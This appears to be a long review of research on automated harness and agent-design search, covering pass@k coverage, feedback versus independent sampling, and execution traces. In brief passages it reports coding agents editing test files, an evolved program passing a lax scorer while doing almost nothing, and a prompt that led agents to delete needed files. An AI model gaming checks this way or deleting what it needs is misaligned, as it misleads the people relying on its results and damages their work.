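A short search can also succeed because the target model already solves many of the tasks some of the time, so the new harness only has to help the model solve them more often. This would explain why the search by Hu and colleagues improved scores much more in reading and maths than in science, where they suspected that GPT-3.5 lacked the necessary knowledge. The science scores fit this explanation, since GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought got 29.2% on GPQA, where random guessing among the four options gets 25%.

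Hu and colleagues didn't test this conjecture directly. Testing it would require running the old harness many times on each question to find out which ones GPT-3.5 could ever answer.

### Counting tasks solved at least once

Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy, while pass@k for a large k measures coverage, the share of tasks within the agent's reach. If there are T tasks and the agent solves task i with probability pᵢ on each independent attempt, then

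pass@k = (1/T) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) estimates this by making n attempts per task, with n at least k, and counting the successes, c. The estimate for one task is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One success in four attempts gives a pass@2 of 1/2, because three of the six possible pairs contain the success.

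Suppose a model with its old harness solves each of six tasks 20% of the time and never solves four others. A new harness raises its success rate on each of those six to 80%. A larger model with the old harness solves eight of the ten tasks, each 30% of the time.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@20 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, old harness | 12% | 35% | 59% | 60% |
| Small model, new harness | 48% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
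| Larger model, old harness | 24% | 61% | 80% | 80% |

The new harness quadruples pass@1 without making any new task solvable. This is elicitation, which means the agent succeeds more often on tasks it could already solve. Expansion would mean solving tasks that the old agent couldn't solve in any number of attempts. With one attempt per task, the larger model is half as accurate as the small model with the new harness, but by the fourth attempt it has solved more tasks.

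This use of pass@k comes from a debate about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that trained models beat their original versions when given one attempt, but the original versions did better when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

Pass@k has two weaknesses. A model that fails a task 64 times in a row may still be able to solve it, since that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4.6%. When k is large, a model can also pass by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that reached 100% on a set of probability problems with 8,192 attempts, because the problems had only 30 distinct answers. On GPQA, ten random guesses would include the right option 94% of the time,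 so pass@k can't settle Hu and colleagues' conjecture there.

### A lead that disappears with more attempts

In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) applied this test to harness search. They used Lee and colleagues' Meta-Harness with Claude Opus 5 as the meta agent and 20 iterations of up to two candidates each. They ran the old and new harnesses 64 or 128 times on every test task. For comparison, they also ran the old harness with a stronger model, or with the same model set to reason for longer.

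| Tasks | Target model | Yardstick | Test tasks | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three text datasets | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | 412 | 64 |
| Questions that need two searches (HotpotQA) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 300 | 128 |
| Operating simulated apps (AppWorld) | GPT-OSS-120B, medium reasoning | The same model, high reasoning | 168 | 128 |

On the text datasets, the model predicts a diagnosis from symptoms, the criminal charges in a legal case (LawBench), and the starting chemicals of a reaction (USPTO). The old harness shows the model a changing selection of solved examples. The new one organises the same examples into a memory and retrieves those relevant to each case. Each cell below gives pass@1, then pass@64.

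| Dataset | 20B, old harness | 20B, new harness | 120B, old harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 82.1, 95.8 | 84.7, 94.8 | 85.1, 95.8 |
| Criminal charges | 18.9, 53.0 | 44.0, 56.0 | 28.0, 60.0 |
| Chemistry | 6.3, 28.0 | 9.6, 32.0 | 16.9, 35.0 |

On LawBench, the small model with the new harness led the model six times its size by 16 points with one attempt. The lead was gone by 11 attempts, and at 64 the small model trailed by 4 points. That gap is only four cases out of 100 and could be due to chance, but the loss of a 16-point lead is much harder to explain that way.

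Most of the LawBench gain came from abilities the small model already had. The new harness added 25.1 points to pass@1, and 21.0 of them came from 49 cases that the model had solved at least once with the old harness. The model also solved seven new cases and lost four old ones. The new cases contributed 4.6 points, so the model solved them about two-thirds of the time on average. That is too often for luck, so the search also expanded what the model could do somewhat. On the chemistry dataset, the model also solved seven new tasks, but only about 3% of the time, or once or twice in 64 attempts.

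Kim and colleagues also searched for a harness for the 120B model. Its pass@1 on LawBench rose from 28.0 to 38.7, while its pass@64 fell from 60 to 59.

Coverage depends partly on how much the attempts differ. In the text experiments, the models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their output, so the attempts differed mainly in the examples or memory that the harness supplied. When Kim and colleagues reused one fixed memory for all 64 attempts, the new harness's pass@64 on LawBench fell from 56 to 53, the same as the old harness's. Its pass@1 hardly changed.

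### The hardest questions

On HotpotQA and AppWorld, the new harnesses came close to the yardsticks overall and sometimes beat them, but the results were less favourable when tasks were separated by difficulty. The table shows the share of hard tasks solved at least once in 128 attempts. The harness figures are ranges across two searches.

| Hard tasks | Old harness | New harnesses | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
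| HotpotQA | 70.7% | 70.7% to 73.2% | 78.0% |
| AppWorld | 82.5% | 88.9% to 92.1% | 92.1% |

Neither harness beat the yardstick on hard tasks at any number of attempts. But the HotpotQA percentages are consistent with a set of only 41 hard questions. If so, the new harnesses made at most one more question solvable, and the larger model made three more solvable. The AppWorld percentages are consistent with 63 hard tasks, which would mean the new harnesses made four to six more solvable. That is a substantial expansion, and the better harness matched the coverage of longer reasoning.

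Selecting a poor candidate doesn't explain the HotpotQA result. Kim and colleagues tested all 40 candidates from one search, and every one scored below the larger model on the hard questions at every number of attempts. When they repeated the search with more hard questions, pass@1 on hard questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model's 59.5%, but coverage stayed at 73.2%. Allowing each attempt more model calls and searches didn't raise average coverage either.

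Other models did better overall. With a new harness, GPT-OSS-20B reached 89.0% coverage on HotpotQA, compared with 85.3% for GPT-OSS-120B with the old harness. So a new harness can sometimes give a small model higher coverage than a much larger model using the old one, at least when easy and hard questions are counted together.

### A search query that opened new evidence

One HotpotQA question is about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The old harness searched once, then repeated the question as its second query. In 128 attempts, it never found the article on the producer, George Litto, and the model answered that the text didn't mention the producer. The new harness used the name found in the first search as its second query. It reached the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

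Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* why repetition can't replace such a change. If the second query depends on the result of the first, an agent that can search only once will fail however often it tries. They therefore measure coverage under limits on both the number of attempts and the number of steps per attempt. The old harness for the *Blow Out* question did allow two searches but wasted the second.

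This case counts as expansion for the agent, although the model gained no new ability. Qwen3-8B could already read the article and pick out the answer, but the old harness never gave it the article. Whether a gain counts as expansion therefore depends on the starting harness as well as the model. The text tasks offer fewer opportunities for expansion because the model can't look up more information.

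### Retries and repaired faults

If a new harness mainly makes the model succeed more often, then retrying with the old harness should produce much of the same gain, provided something can pick out the successful attempt. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared new harnesses with retries in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89 command-line tasks. Each method was allowed five attempts per task, and the scores are averages over three models.

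| Method | Without tests | Tests pick out a success |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Five successive versions of the harness | 67.4 | 79.0 |

Retries did better in both settings. When tests were available, the harness the search selected scored only 69.7 on a single attempt, so most of the rise to 79.0 came from the five attempts. But retries are this effective only if tests are available whenever someone uses the agent, while a better harness would keep its advantage without them. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran the search on 45 tasks and tested the best harness on 34 others. The average score was 63.2 both before and after the search. A test this small could miss a gain of a few points, and five versions is a very short search.

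Other searches did improve results on new tasks, and Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, traced where such gains came from. They ran the same three-round search for eight programming languages and three models, with 20 software repairs for the search and 50 for the test in each language. Three faults were common enough to detect automatically:

- The agent edited a test file, which clashed with the hidden tests and spoiled an otherwise correct repair.
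- It submitted code that didn't compile.
- It submitted a repair without running the relevant test.

A one-line rule can prevent each of these, which helps explain why three rounds were enough. The right rule depends on the language. Code that didn't compile made up 70% of the detected faults in C++ but under 10% in Go. A harness developed for JavaScript, which needs no compiling, had no rule to check that code compiles. On TypeScript, it did worse than the minimal starting harness, because TypeScript's test tools often run code that the official check rejects.

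The search produced no gain in Python, where the detected faults were rarest, and little gain with GPT-5-mini, which rarely made those faults in any language. GPT-5-mini had room to improve, since it was the weakest of the three models with a standard hand-designed harness. But its remaining failures came from not finding the buggy code or not working out a correct repair, which no simple rule can fix.

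Yang and colleagues found no case where the new harness produced a repair that the model couldn't have written without it. They limit this claim to the faults they could detect, and they noticed the link with Python and GPT-5-mini only after seeing the results. They ran each search only once and didn't measure coverage over many attempts, so their study is weaker evidence against expansion than Kim and colleagues' curves.

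### How far a few iterations can go

The gap between an agent's coverage and its pass@1 limits how much a new harness can gain without making new tasks solvable. On LawBench, the gap with the old harness was 34 points, and the search gained 21 points on tasks the model could already solve. On the chemistry dataset, the gap was 22 points, but the search gained only 3 of those points. Running the old harness many times before a search can therefore show the most that elicitation could add, but not how much of that gain the search will achieve.

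A low starting score is, by itself, weak evidence of how much a model can gain from a search. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, two models started at or near zero on a task of finding anomalies in sensor data. Gemma 4 26B went from 5.0% to 99.4% after the search gave it a simpler database tool, cut its tools from more than 40 to seven, and explained how the tables were named. Ministral 3 8B stayed at zero on this task and on another. Over seven tasks, Gemma gained 48.8 points on average and Ministral gained 15.5.

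Very strong models also gain little, because they have few failures left to fix. In the SWE-bench Verified experiment by Lin and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 gained far less than the mid-range Qwen3-235B. But the weaker Qwen3-32B, which started at 3.6%, gained only 4.4 points. A weak model may be unable to use a harness even when it contains the help the model needs. On another benchmark, Qwen3-32B loaded the new instructions in only 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus. When the instructions were loaded, Qwen3-32B followed them 14% of the time and Opus 76%.

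Hard tasks also give a search less signal. Suppose one harness raises the success rate on ten hard tasks from 0% to 2%, and another raises it on ten easier tasks from 30% to 80%. On a validation set of 100 tasks, the first adds 0.2 points to the average score and the second adds 5. Even with the first harness, a single run of the ten hard tasks would produce no successes 82% of the time. A search that selects by average score will almost always pick the second harness, even if the first could lead to solutions for tasks that no earlier design could solve.

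More detailed scoring can make progress on hard tasks visible. Wang and colleagues tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 unfamiliar games scored level by level. Each agent could revise its own harness while playing, within a limit of 2,000 actions. Compared with a fixed harness, this raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. In one game, Terra went from 11.8 to a perfect 100. The agents wrote tools for comparing screens and mapping routes, which the starting harness lacked. But they adapted the harness to each game separately, so these gains don't show that a harness developed on some hard games would help with others.

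## Whether the search learns or only draws more samples

A search can raise its best score without learning anything, because the best of 30 designs tends to beat the best of 10 even if the meta agent never sees a result. In such a search, the nth design has a 1 in n chance of beating all the earlier ones, so 30 designs set about three new records after the first. These records would look like breakthroughs on a graph of the best score, even though the thirtieth design is no better on average than the first.

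This makes independent sampling the right control. The same meta agent gets the same task description and writes the same number of designs, but without seeing how earlier ones scored, and the system tests them all and keeps the best. If this works as well as the full search, the iterations only drew more samples from the meta agent's prior. If the full search does better, earlier results must have improved later proposals. Hu and colleagues did not include this control in their main experiments.

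### Hiding past designs from the meta agent

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, added one. They repeated Meta Agent Search on four of its datasets, with the same two models. Each search had 30 iterations, and they ran three searches per setting. The settings differed in what GPT-4o saw before it wrote a design:

- every earlier design with its score, as in the original method
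- only the seven hand-made agents in the starting library, with their scores
- the seven highest-scoring agents so far

The second setting is close to independent sampling because GPT-4o receives nothing the search has produced. The table shows the test scores of the agents that did best on the training questions.

| Dataset | Starting library | All past designs shown | None shown | Best seven shown |
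|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (DROP) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Maths (MGSM) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| Multi-task (MMLU) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Drawing 30 designs without feedback and keeping the best one raised the average by 6.9 points, while showing GPT-4o all its past designs raised it by only 3.2 points. Most of the difference comes from maths. If the spreads that El and colleagues report are standard deviations across runs, the 3.7-point gap has a margin of error of about 4 points. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit from seeing past designs unlikely, but it doesn't prove that seeing them does harm.

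The original searches by Hu and colleagues, which also showed all past designs, gained an average of 8.7 points on the same four datasets. The hand-made agents scored about the same in both studies, so the difference comes from the searches. It may be due to luck, since Hu and colleagues ran only one search per dataset.

El and colleagues conclude that showing the best seven designs improves the search further. Training scores did improve. The best agents averaged 60.3 with the best seven shown and 60.0 with none shown, and the top 15 agents from each search averaged 53.1 and 51.2, respectively. But the average test score was 0.7 points lower with the best seven shown. The margin of error is about 4 points, so showing them could still raise the test score by up to 3 points.

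A lack of variety among the designs may explain why a better average agent didn't lead to a better winner. El and colleagues compared which questions each agent answered correctly, and the agents overlapped most when GPT-4o's prompt included the best seven past designs. The best of 30 scores depends on their spread as well as their average, so a search that makes its designs both better and more alike can end up with a winner that scores about the same. In maths, 95.3% of the training questions were solved by at least one of the 90 agents from three searches when the prompt included no past designs, compared with 93.0% with the best seven and 89.1% with all of them.

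Showing GPT-4o every past design produced the least similar agents, but partly because many of them were bad. In science, the top 15 agents from this setting averaged 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of them almost certainly failed to return usable answers. The growing archive may have led GPT-4o to copy faulty code, or it may have made the prompt too long to use well. El and colleagues didn't separate these explanations. They also estimated when designed agents would repay their design cost, and only agents from searches that showed no past designs ever did.

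### Two simple baselines

The same control has done surprisingly well against more elaborate systems. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve, which evolves programs from an archive, with two baselines, independent sampling and sequential conditioned sampling. The second baseline generates 20 programs, then generates another 20 using a prompt that includes three random programs from the first batch that ran without errors, along with their scores. It continues for ten batches and then starts over. Because it never favours high-scoring programs, it tests whether examples help even without selection by score.

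Each of the three methods had a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematics problems, which paid for 500 to 800 rounds of ShinkaEvolve. The table counts the problems by how each baseline's best result compared with ShinkaEvolve's.

| Baseline | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Sequential conditioned sampling | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Gideoni and colleagues report that the two simpler methods matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and six of the nine problems. Independent sampling did slightly worse than ShinkaEvolve overall, so seeing earlier programs probably helped somewhat. But randomly chosen examples were enough to get that benefit, and ShinkaEvolve's rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive varied produced no visible further improvement.

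The baselines did even better on ALE-Bench, a collection of programming-contest tasks that score programs on how well they solve hard optimisation problems. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten tasks tested. Each method could write only 50 programs per task, about as many as a typical agent search. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve wastes some of a short run on small edits, or that building on its own early programs commits it to a poor approach.

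These comparisons involve ordinary programs, whose scores are much less noisy than agents' scores. When Gideoni and colleagues tried independent sampling on agent design, it did as well as ShinkaEvolve, but noise in the scores affected which agent each method chose.

Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem. With only one run per method, a comparison can be wrong about which method is best. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) compares three evolutionary methods on five tasks and finds that their ranking changes when each method may split its budget over several runs. The best split between many short runs and a few long ones depends on the method, the task and the budget.

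### Paying for both sides in tokens

An evolutionary search puts earlier programs in its prompts, so each proposal uses more tokens than an independent sample. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference over 600 runs of 200 iterations with GPT-5-mini. A proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, and an independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. On average, a proposal used 5.7 times as many tokens as an independent sample.

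The table shows how much better evolution did than independent sampling, first with equal numbers of proposals and then with equal numbers of tokens. The ranges cover the three evolutionary methods.

| Task | Lead at equal proposals | Lead at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Sending data between clouds | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Circle packing | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
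| Scheduling transactions | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| Serving language models | 0% | 0% |

At equal tokens, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Its lead averaged only 9% at equal proposals, and giving independent sampling almost six times as many tries reduced it only to 7%. The table therefore gives little support to Oved and colleagues' view that much of evolution's usual advantage comes from unfair accounting. With the larger budget, sampling had nearly stopped improving, and on four of the five tasks the last doubling added less than 1.5%. Evolution was still improving, so its lead might have grown with more tokens.

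Checking the winning programs changed the results more than counting tokens did. One method appeared to beat sampling by a factor of five at scheduling transactions, but its program scheduled only 3 of the 300, and the scoring code accepted that. Excluding such programs cut the lead to 2%.

The results also depend on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a similar pattern on the two mathematical tasks. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the other three tasks, evolution led by 30% on average at equal tokens. Its lead was more than 50% on the task of sending data between clouds, where it had almost no lead with GPT-5-mini.

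Feedback can help more when the budget is smaller. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave each method 600,000 tokens per problem on 40 ALE-Bench problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the programs. They separated two kinds of learning that evolutionary search combines: revising a program after seeing its test results, and keeping an archive of many programs.

| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
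|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve (reimplemented) | 27 | 1,402 |
| One long chain of revisions | 36 | 1,458 |
| Many short chains, each from scratch | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve: short chains that build on the best program | 41 | 1,542 |

Short chains of up to six revisions beat independent sampling by 133 points, although they tested only about half as many programs. They beat ShinkaEvolve by 158 points. Old programs filled almost half of a typical ShinkaEvolve prompt, which explains why it tested so few programs. But prompt length doesn't fully explain the gap, because ShinkaEvolve still scored 108 points below FlashEvolve even with twice the tokens. It also gained less from each program it tested.

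Carrying the best program from one chain to the next, as FlashEvolve does, brought no clear benefit. In a separate test with five runs per method, it added 41 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Test feedback on the program being revised did help, and a few revisions were enough to benefit from it.

FlashEvolve led independent sampling by 260 points on the ten of the 40 problems that Xu and colleagues used to develop it, but by only 67 on the other 30, where the lead could be due to chance. Its lead on two other sets of problems was also too small to rule out chance. Short chains from scratch led sampling by 78 points with GPT-5.2, but by hardly anything with Gemini 3 Flash.

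### Deleted code that comes back

Final scores don't show how a long search uses its budget, so in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed every program from 121 runs of 100 iterations each, across four evolutionary systems. In the median run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the program's lineage. These lines typically came back five iterations after they were deleted.

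Some of this repetition is reasonable, since undoing a failed change restores the old lines. The share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs, but the stock of deleted lines also grows during a run, so a new line becomes more likely to match one of them even if the model's behaviour stays the same. The rise therefore doesn't show that the search was running out of ideas. The 30% figure is better evidence that the systems keep a poor record of what they have tried.

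The winning program was typically four to six generations away from the starting program, so most of the 100 iterations produced programs that were not ancestors of the winner. Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 prompts that had produced a new best program and ran each one ten more times. The new programs typically scored 76% as high as the original, and almost none were identical to it. The original improvements were therefore partly lucky samples that the search then kept. A new best is often only slightly better than its parent, so many of the repeats may have been worse than the program they started from.

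Much of the late progress on the mathematical tasks came from adjusting numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and tuned their numerical settings with Bayesian optimization, using 24 tests each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the whole run. Structural changes were more likely than the average edit to raise a program's score, but the model most often changed numbers.

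### Stepping stones and the Darwin Gödel Machine

The main argument for a long search is that good designs may need parts that don't improve an agent on their own. Suppose the best agent needs three ideas, and each appears in one design in ten, independently of the others. Independent sampling produces a design with all three once in 1,000 tries on average. A search that stores the ideas it finds needs each to appear only once, which takes about 18 tries on average, and can then combine them.

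In the ARC search by Hu and colleagues, the meta agent did reuse its own earlier ideas, since its best agent combined three ideas that had scored poorly at first. But this is a single search described after the fact, and no one tested 25 independently drawn designs on the same puzzles to see whether one would do as well. El and colleagues left ARC out of their experiment.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is designed more explicitly around stepping stones. It starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of every descendant that can still edit code. In each iteration it picks a parent from the archive, and OpenAI's o1 reads the log of a task the parent failed and suggests one improvement. The parent then makes that change to its own code. The logs give the Darwin Gödel Machine much more to learn from than Meta Agent Search, where GPT-4o saw only scores.

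Its rule for choosing parents favours agents that score well and have few offspring. An agent that solves a share a of its tasks and has n working offspring gets the weight

w = 1 / [(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) (1 + n)]

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no offspring has a selection weight of 0.5, about ten times that of an agent that solves 20% and also has no offspring. Once the stronger agent has ten working offspring, its weight falls to 0.045, about the same as the weaker agent's. Weak agents therefore always keep some chance of being selected.

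Zhang and colleagues removed parts of this method and ran each version for 80 iterations. The starting agent solved 20% of the SWE-bench tasks and 14% of the Polyglot tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

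The archive mattered. Eighty changes gained almost nothing when each had to build on the last, because one bad change harmed every agent built after it. Always building on the best agent worked better, but still fell short of the full method. On SWE-bench, two of the final agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, and a search that always modified the best agent would not have built on them.

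The smaller differences are less certain. On Polyglot's 50 tasks, the gap between 38% and 30% is four tasks (19 against 15). Three runs of the full method averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a lucky run of the full method is unlikely to explain the gap, but the paper gives only one score for each reduced version. The full method also cost about $22,000 on SWE-bench, compared with $10,000 for each of the last two versions in the table. Of its offspring, 51% could still edit code, compared with 32.5% for those two versions, so its 80 iterations produced about 41 working agents, compared with 26 for each of them.

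None of these versions tests independent sampling, which would mean making 80 separate changes to the starting agent and keeping the best result. The version that always modifies the latest agent can't stand in for this test, because its mistakes accumulate, while every independent change would start from a working agent. The experiment shows that an archive beats two simpler ways of choosing a parent, but not how much of the 30-point gain on SWE-bench required building on earlier changes.

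The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that chooses agents based on the performance of each agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. An agent's own score can poorly predict how its descendants will perform, as the two dips on SWE-bench illustrate.

### When more iterations pay

Feedback helps most when first drafts usually fail for reasons the meta agent can discover. Gideoni and colleagues also tested their baselines on ten machine-learning competitions, allowing 24 hours per competition, and compared them with AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such competitions. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two, even though it could debug each program until the program ran. Sequential conditioned sampling, which also shows the model earlier programs, matched or beat AIDE on six.

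Iterations also help when many small edits can improve a good solution. Oved and colleagues say this is why evolution kept a large lead on the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. On their other tasks, GPT-5-mini could write from scratch a program nearly as good as the evolved one.

A third case that favours search is a model whose independent samples soon stop improving. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a search for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different services. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 64 programs in each of ten runs per method. When the prompt stayed the same, the best score hardly rose after the first few programs, while all three evolutionary versions kept improving. Comparing the methods by number of programs rather than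 tokens favours evolution, but extra independent samples would probably have added little. Many agent searches also produce about 64 candidates, far fewer than the 8,000 samples per task in the study by Oved and colleagues.

Even useful feedback has to justify its price. Suppose an independent sample beats the current best with probability p, and a proposal that uses feedback does so with probability q but costs c times as much, including the test. For the price of one such proposal, a search could draw c samples, so feedback pays for itself in the next step only if

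q > 1 − (1 − p)^c

If p is 1% and c is 5.7, as in the study by Oved and colleagues, q has to be above 5.6%. Their tests used no tokens, so the longer prompts accounted for the whole difference in price.

The condition is much easier to meet in agent design, because each test calls a model many times. If a test costs $10, an independent proposal 10 cents and a proposal with feedback 57 cents, c is only about 1.05, and q only has to exceed 1.05%. Results from ordinary program search may therefore make feedback look less worthwhile than it is for agents. This advantage shrinks if the meta agent reads long records between tests. If that reading costs as much as the $10 test, c is about 2, and feedback has to nearly double the chance of an improvement.

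## How execution traces make each test worth more

A single test of an agent design can cost several dollars, so each test in a short search has to yield a lot of information. An execution trace shows where the agent went wrong, which a score alone doesn't, and a meta agent that finds the mistake may be able to fix it on the next try.

### One failure, as a score and as a trace

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to name an episode of a 1980s television series from a short plot summary in which the hero helps catch a smuggler with diplomatic immunity. The answer is "Illusion", an episode of *Manimal*. The agent's search tool returned the first 512 words of each matching document. A fan blog contained the title, but far below an opening about *The Sound of Music*. The tool returned this blog between 25 and 44 times in each of three attempts,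 but the agent never opened it. In every attempt, the agent identified the series and the plot, used up its 32 turns and guessed a title, in one case "The Illusionist".

A score records this as three wrong answers. The harness scored 46% over the whole test set, which could be due to a poor prompt, too few turns, a bad search tool or a weak target model. Each needs a different fix. The trace narrows down the cause because it shows that the model repeatedly received the right document without the passage it needed.

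Claude Opus 5, the meta agent, changed the search tool. It still returns a document's opening, but it now also slides a window through the rest of the text and returns the passage with the most words from the query. With the new harness, the first search in all three attempts returned the passage with the title, and all three succeeded. The same revision also added a new prompt, the ability to search with several queries at once, and a guard against running out of time. Ursekar and colleagues didn't test the changes separately.

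Opus never saw this trace, because the question was a test task. It may have found the fault in traces of other tasks or by reading the search tool's code. The example shows that a trace can reveal such a fault, but not that Opus needed a trace to find it.

A score on 100 tasks has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits, some of which are lost to noise. A list of which tasks failed can carry up to 100 bits, and the traces carry far more, though most of that information is irrelevant. In the hidden-sequence puzzle described earlier, knowing the position of the first mistake cut the worst case from 100,000 tries to 46. A trace can help a search in the same way if the meta agent can find the mistake in it.

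### Meta-Harness step by step

GEPA, a forerunner from 2025, runs a prompt on some tasks, has a model reflect on the traces, and rewrites the prompt. According to Lee and colleagues, it looks at one candidate at a time and uses 2,000 to 8,000 tokens of fixed-format feedback per step. This works well when a task takes only one or a few model calls. But a harness can fail because of a choice it made many steps earlier, and finding that choice may require comparing several designs.

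Meta-Harness, which Lee and colleagues published in March 2026, leaves the choice of what to read to the meta agent:

1. The system tests a few existing harnesses and makes a folder for each, with its code, scores and traces.
2. A coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, searches the folders with ordinary command-line tools. It has to be selective, because the files soon exceed what a model can read at once.
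3. It looks for causes of failure and writes one or more new harnesses, each a single Python file. No rule determines which earlier design it starts from or how much it changes.
4. A quick check rejects code that doesn't run.
5. A separate program tests the remaining harnesses and adds their folders to the collection.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, the system runs the best designs on the test tasks.

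Lee and colleagues estimate that one evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, compared with at most 26,000 in six earlier methods. In the TerminalBench-2 search, 40% of the files the coding agent read were traces and 41% were harness code.

The log of that search shows how the coding agent used the records. The starting harness scored 64.4%. The first two revisions fixed different suspected bugs, but both also used a new prompt with instructions to clean up, and they scored only 58.9% and 57.8%. The coding agent concluded that the new prompt had made the target delete things it still needed. Its third revision therefore kept two bug fixes and restored the old prompt, which raised the score to 63.3%. The next three revisions also lowered the score. The seventh left the existing steps alone and added a snapshot of the available files, languages and tools to the first prompt,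 and it became the best design of the run.

These percentages are consistent with scores out of 90 task runs. If there were 90 runs, the first two drops amount to five and six fewer successes, which could easily be chance. A trace in which an agent deletes a file and then fails because the file is missing is much stronger evidence against a prompt than either drop. But a meta agent can also invent a convincing cause for a drop that was only noise, and Lee and colleagues didn't check its explanations by rerunning the designs.

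In the last of the ten iterations, the coding agent used a lesson from a separate, earlier search, so it had more to learn from than those ten iterations. Lee and colleagues also advise running a few searches of three to five iterations each before the main search, to improve the coding agent's instructions. In their experience, better instructions mattered more than the number of iterations or candidates.

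### The text-classification test

The best evidence that traces help comes from a search on the three text datasets described earlier (diagnoses, criminal charges and chemical reactions), with GPT-OSS-120B as the target model. Meta-Harness ran for 20 iterations with two candidates per iteration. Lee and colleagues gave every rival method the same meta agent and the same number of tests. OpenEvolve evolves programs from an archive of earlier ones. They used only one part of TTT-Discover, its rule for choosing which earlier solution to revise. The control, best-of-N, samples candidates independently.

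The table shows the candidates' median and best accuracy on the tasks used for the search. It includes two reduced versions of Meta-Harness in which the meta agent could read all the earlier code and scores but no traces.

| Method | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 34.0 | 44.2 |
| GEPA | 32.6 | 40.2 |
| OpenEvolve | 39.1 | 43.3 |
| TTT-Discover | 34.1 | 45.6 |
| Meta-Harness, code and scores only | 34.6 | 41.3 |
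| Meta-Harness, with written summaries added | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Meta-Harness, with traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

Without traces, Meta-Harness did worse than independent sampling. OpenEvolve and GEPA also did worse, and TTT-Discover did only 1.4 points better. On this task, feedback from scores alone barely helped, much as El and colleagues found for Meta Agent Search. With traces, Meta-Harness's best design beat the best independent sample by 12.5 points, and even its median design beat that sample. Drawing more samples alone wouldn't raise the median like this.

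Lee and colleagues suggest that summaries may hurt because they leave out useful details. The medians with and without summaries are almost equal, so the lower best score with summaries could be luck. The advantage of traces is much larger, but it also comes from one search per version, and the 40 candidates in a search aren't independent. Later candidates build on earlier ones, so one lucky early idea can raise the median.

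The chosen harness starts its prompt with a list of all the valid answers, followed by one relevant example for each answer and pairs of similar examples with different answers. On the test tasks, most of its lead over the best hand-made harness came from the criminal charges task, which has 215 possible answers and where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. It also averaged 73.1% on nine datasets that the search never used, compared with 70.2% for the same hand-made harness, so the traces helped the meta agent find a harness that works beyond the three original datasets.

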